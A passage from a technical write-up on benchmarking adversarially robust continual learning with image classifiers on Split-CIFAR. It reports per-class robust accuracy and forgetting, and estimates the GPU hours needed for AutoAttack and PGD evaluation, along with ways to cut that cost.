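R-BWT is −56.0, and average robust accuracy when learned is 70.0%. The final robust accuracy of each class, again averaged over the runs, is:

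| Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 35 | 17 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 33 | 35 |

These averages combine runs in which a class came early with runs in which it came late, so the files must also include per-class results for each run. In the median run, three classes are below 5%.

Readers can calculate from this that the incremental model keeps 68% of the joint model's standard accuracy but only 51% of its robust accuracy. The matrix also shows that much of the drop in accuracy on a stage happens as soon as the model learns the next one.

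### What it costs, and what to cut first

A larger benchmark needs far more computation. Split-CIFAR-100 with ten stages, five class orders and three seeds requires 15 training runs and produces 150 saved models. After stage i, the tester attacks images from the first i stages, so each run has 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 matrix entries of 1,000 images each. Across all runs, this comes to 825 entries and 825,000 attacks on single images. Attacking only the final models would take 150,000.

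ER with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-10 took Mi and colleagues six minutes per epoch. A stage of Split-CIFAR-100 has half as many new images, so an epoch should take about three minutes. With 50 epochs per stage, one run would take 25 hours and all 15 would take 375 hours, or about 16 days on one GPU. Three joint-training runs of 50 epochs each would add about 38 hours.

AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so its running time depends on how many images resist them all. Each of those images requires 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries without gradients. Calculating a gradient takes roughly three times as long as a plain query, so this is equivalent to about 3,570 gradient steps. If the first attack succeeds, the image requires at most 100 steps, and an image that the model already misclassifies requires almost none.

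Suppose the model still classifies 15% of the images correctly after all the attacks, the first attack component causes errors on 20%, and the model already misclassifies the rest. The average is then about 555 steps per image, or 458 million in total. Training takes 11 steps per image, ten for the attack and one for the update. If each new image is paired with a replayed one, a six-minute epoch corresponds to about 610 steps per second. At that speed, the attacks take around 208 hours. Larger batches would probably make them faster, so this is a cautious estimate.

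| Attack plan for all 15 runs | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the full matrix | 208 |
| AutoAttack on the last row, 20-step PGD on the full matrix | 33 |
| 20-step PGD on the full matrix | 7.5 |

The second row assumes that 10% of the images survive in the final models and another 10% fall to the first component.

AutoAttack on the intermediate models can be cut first, because it accounts for most of the attack time and the headline figure comes from the final models. R-BWT must then use PGD for both of its terms, because subtracting a PGD result from an AutoAttack result would mix forgetting with the difference between the attacks. PGD can badly underestimate forgetting, as it apparently did for Ru and colleagues' GEM model. Running AutoAttack on the diagonal of one run would show whether PGD is underestimating forgetting here too.

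The full matrix is worth computing. The diagonal and the last row are enough for R-BWT, but skipping the other 36 of the 55 entries would save just five hours of PGD.

Using fewer seeds also saves training time. Training each class order once, and repeating two orders with a second seed, takes seven runs instead of 15 and reduces training from 375 to 175 hours. How much precision this loses depends on whether results vary mainly with the class order or with the seed. For Aouaidjia and colleagues' convolutional network, going from three seeds per order to one would leave the standard error at about 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 but raise it from 1.3 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-100, where the seed mattered more. A tester can start with the seven runs and add seeds if the results for the two repeated orders differ greatly between seeds.

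Using fewer test images is a poor way to save computation, because it doesn't shorten training and makes the results for each class much less precise. Cutting the test set from 1,000 to 200 images per stage raises the standard error for a stage at 20% robust accuracy from 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points and leaves only 20 images per class.

The files are small enough to publish easily. The weights of a ResNet-18 take up about 45 megabytes, so all 150 models need less than 7 gigabytes. The predictions for all 825,000 attacked images fit in about one megabyte.
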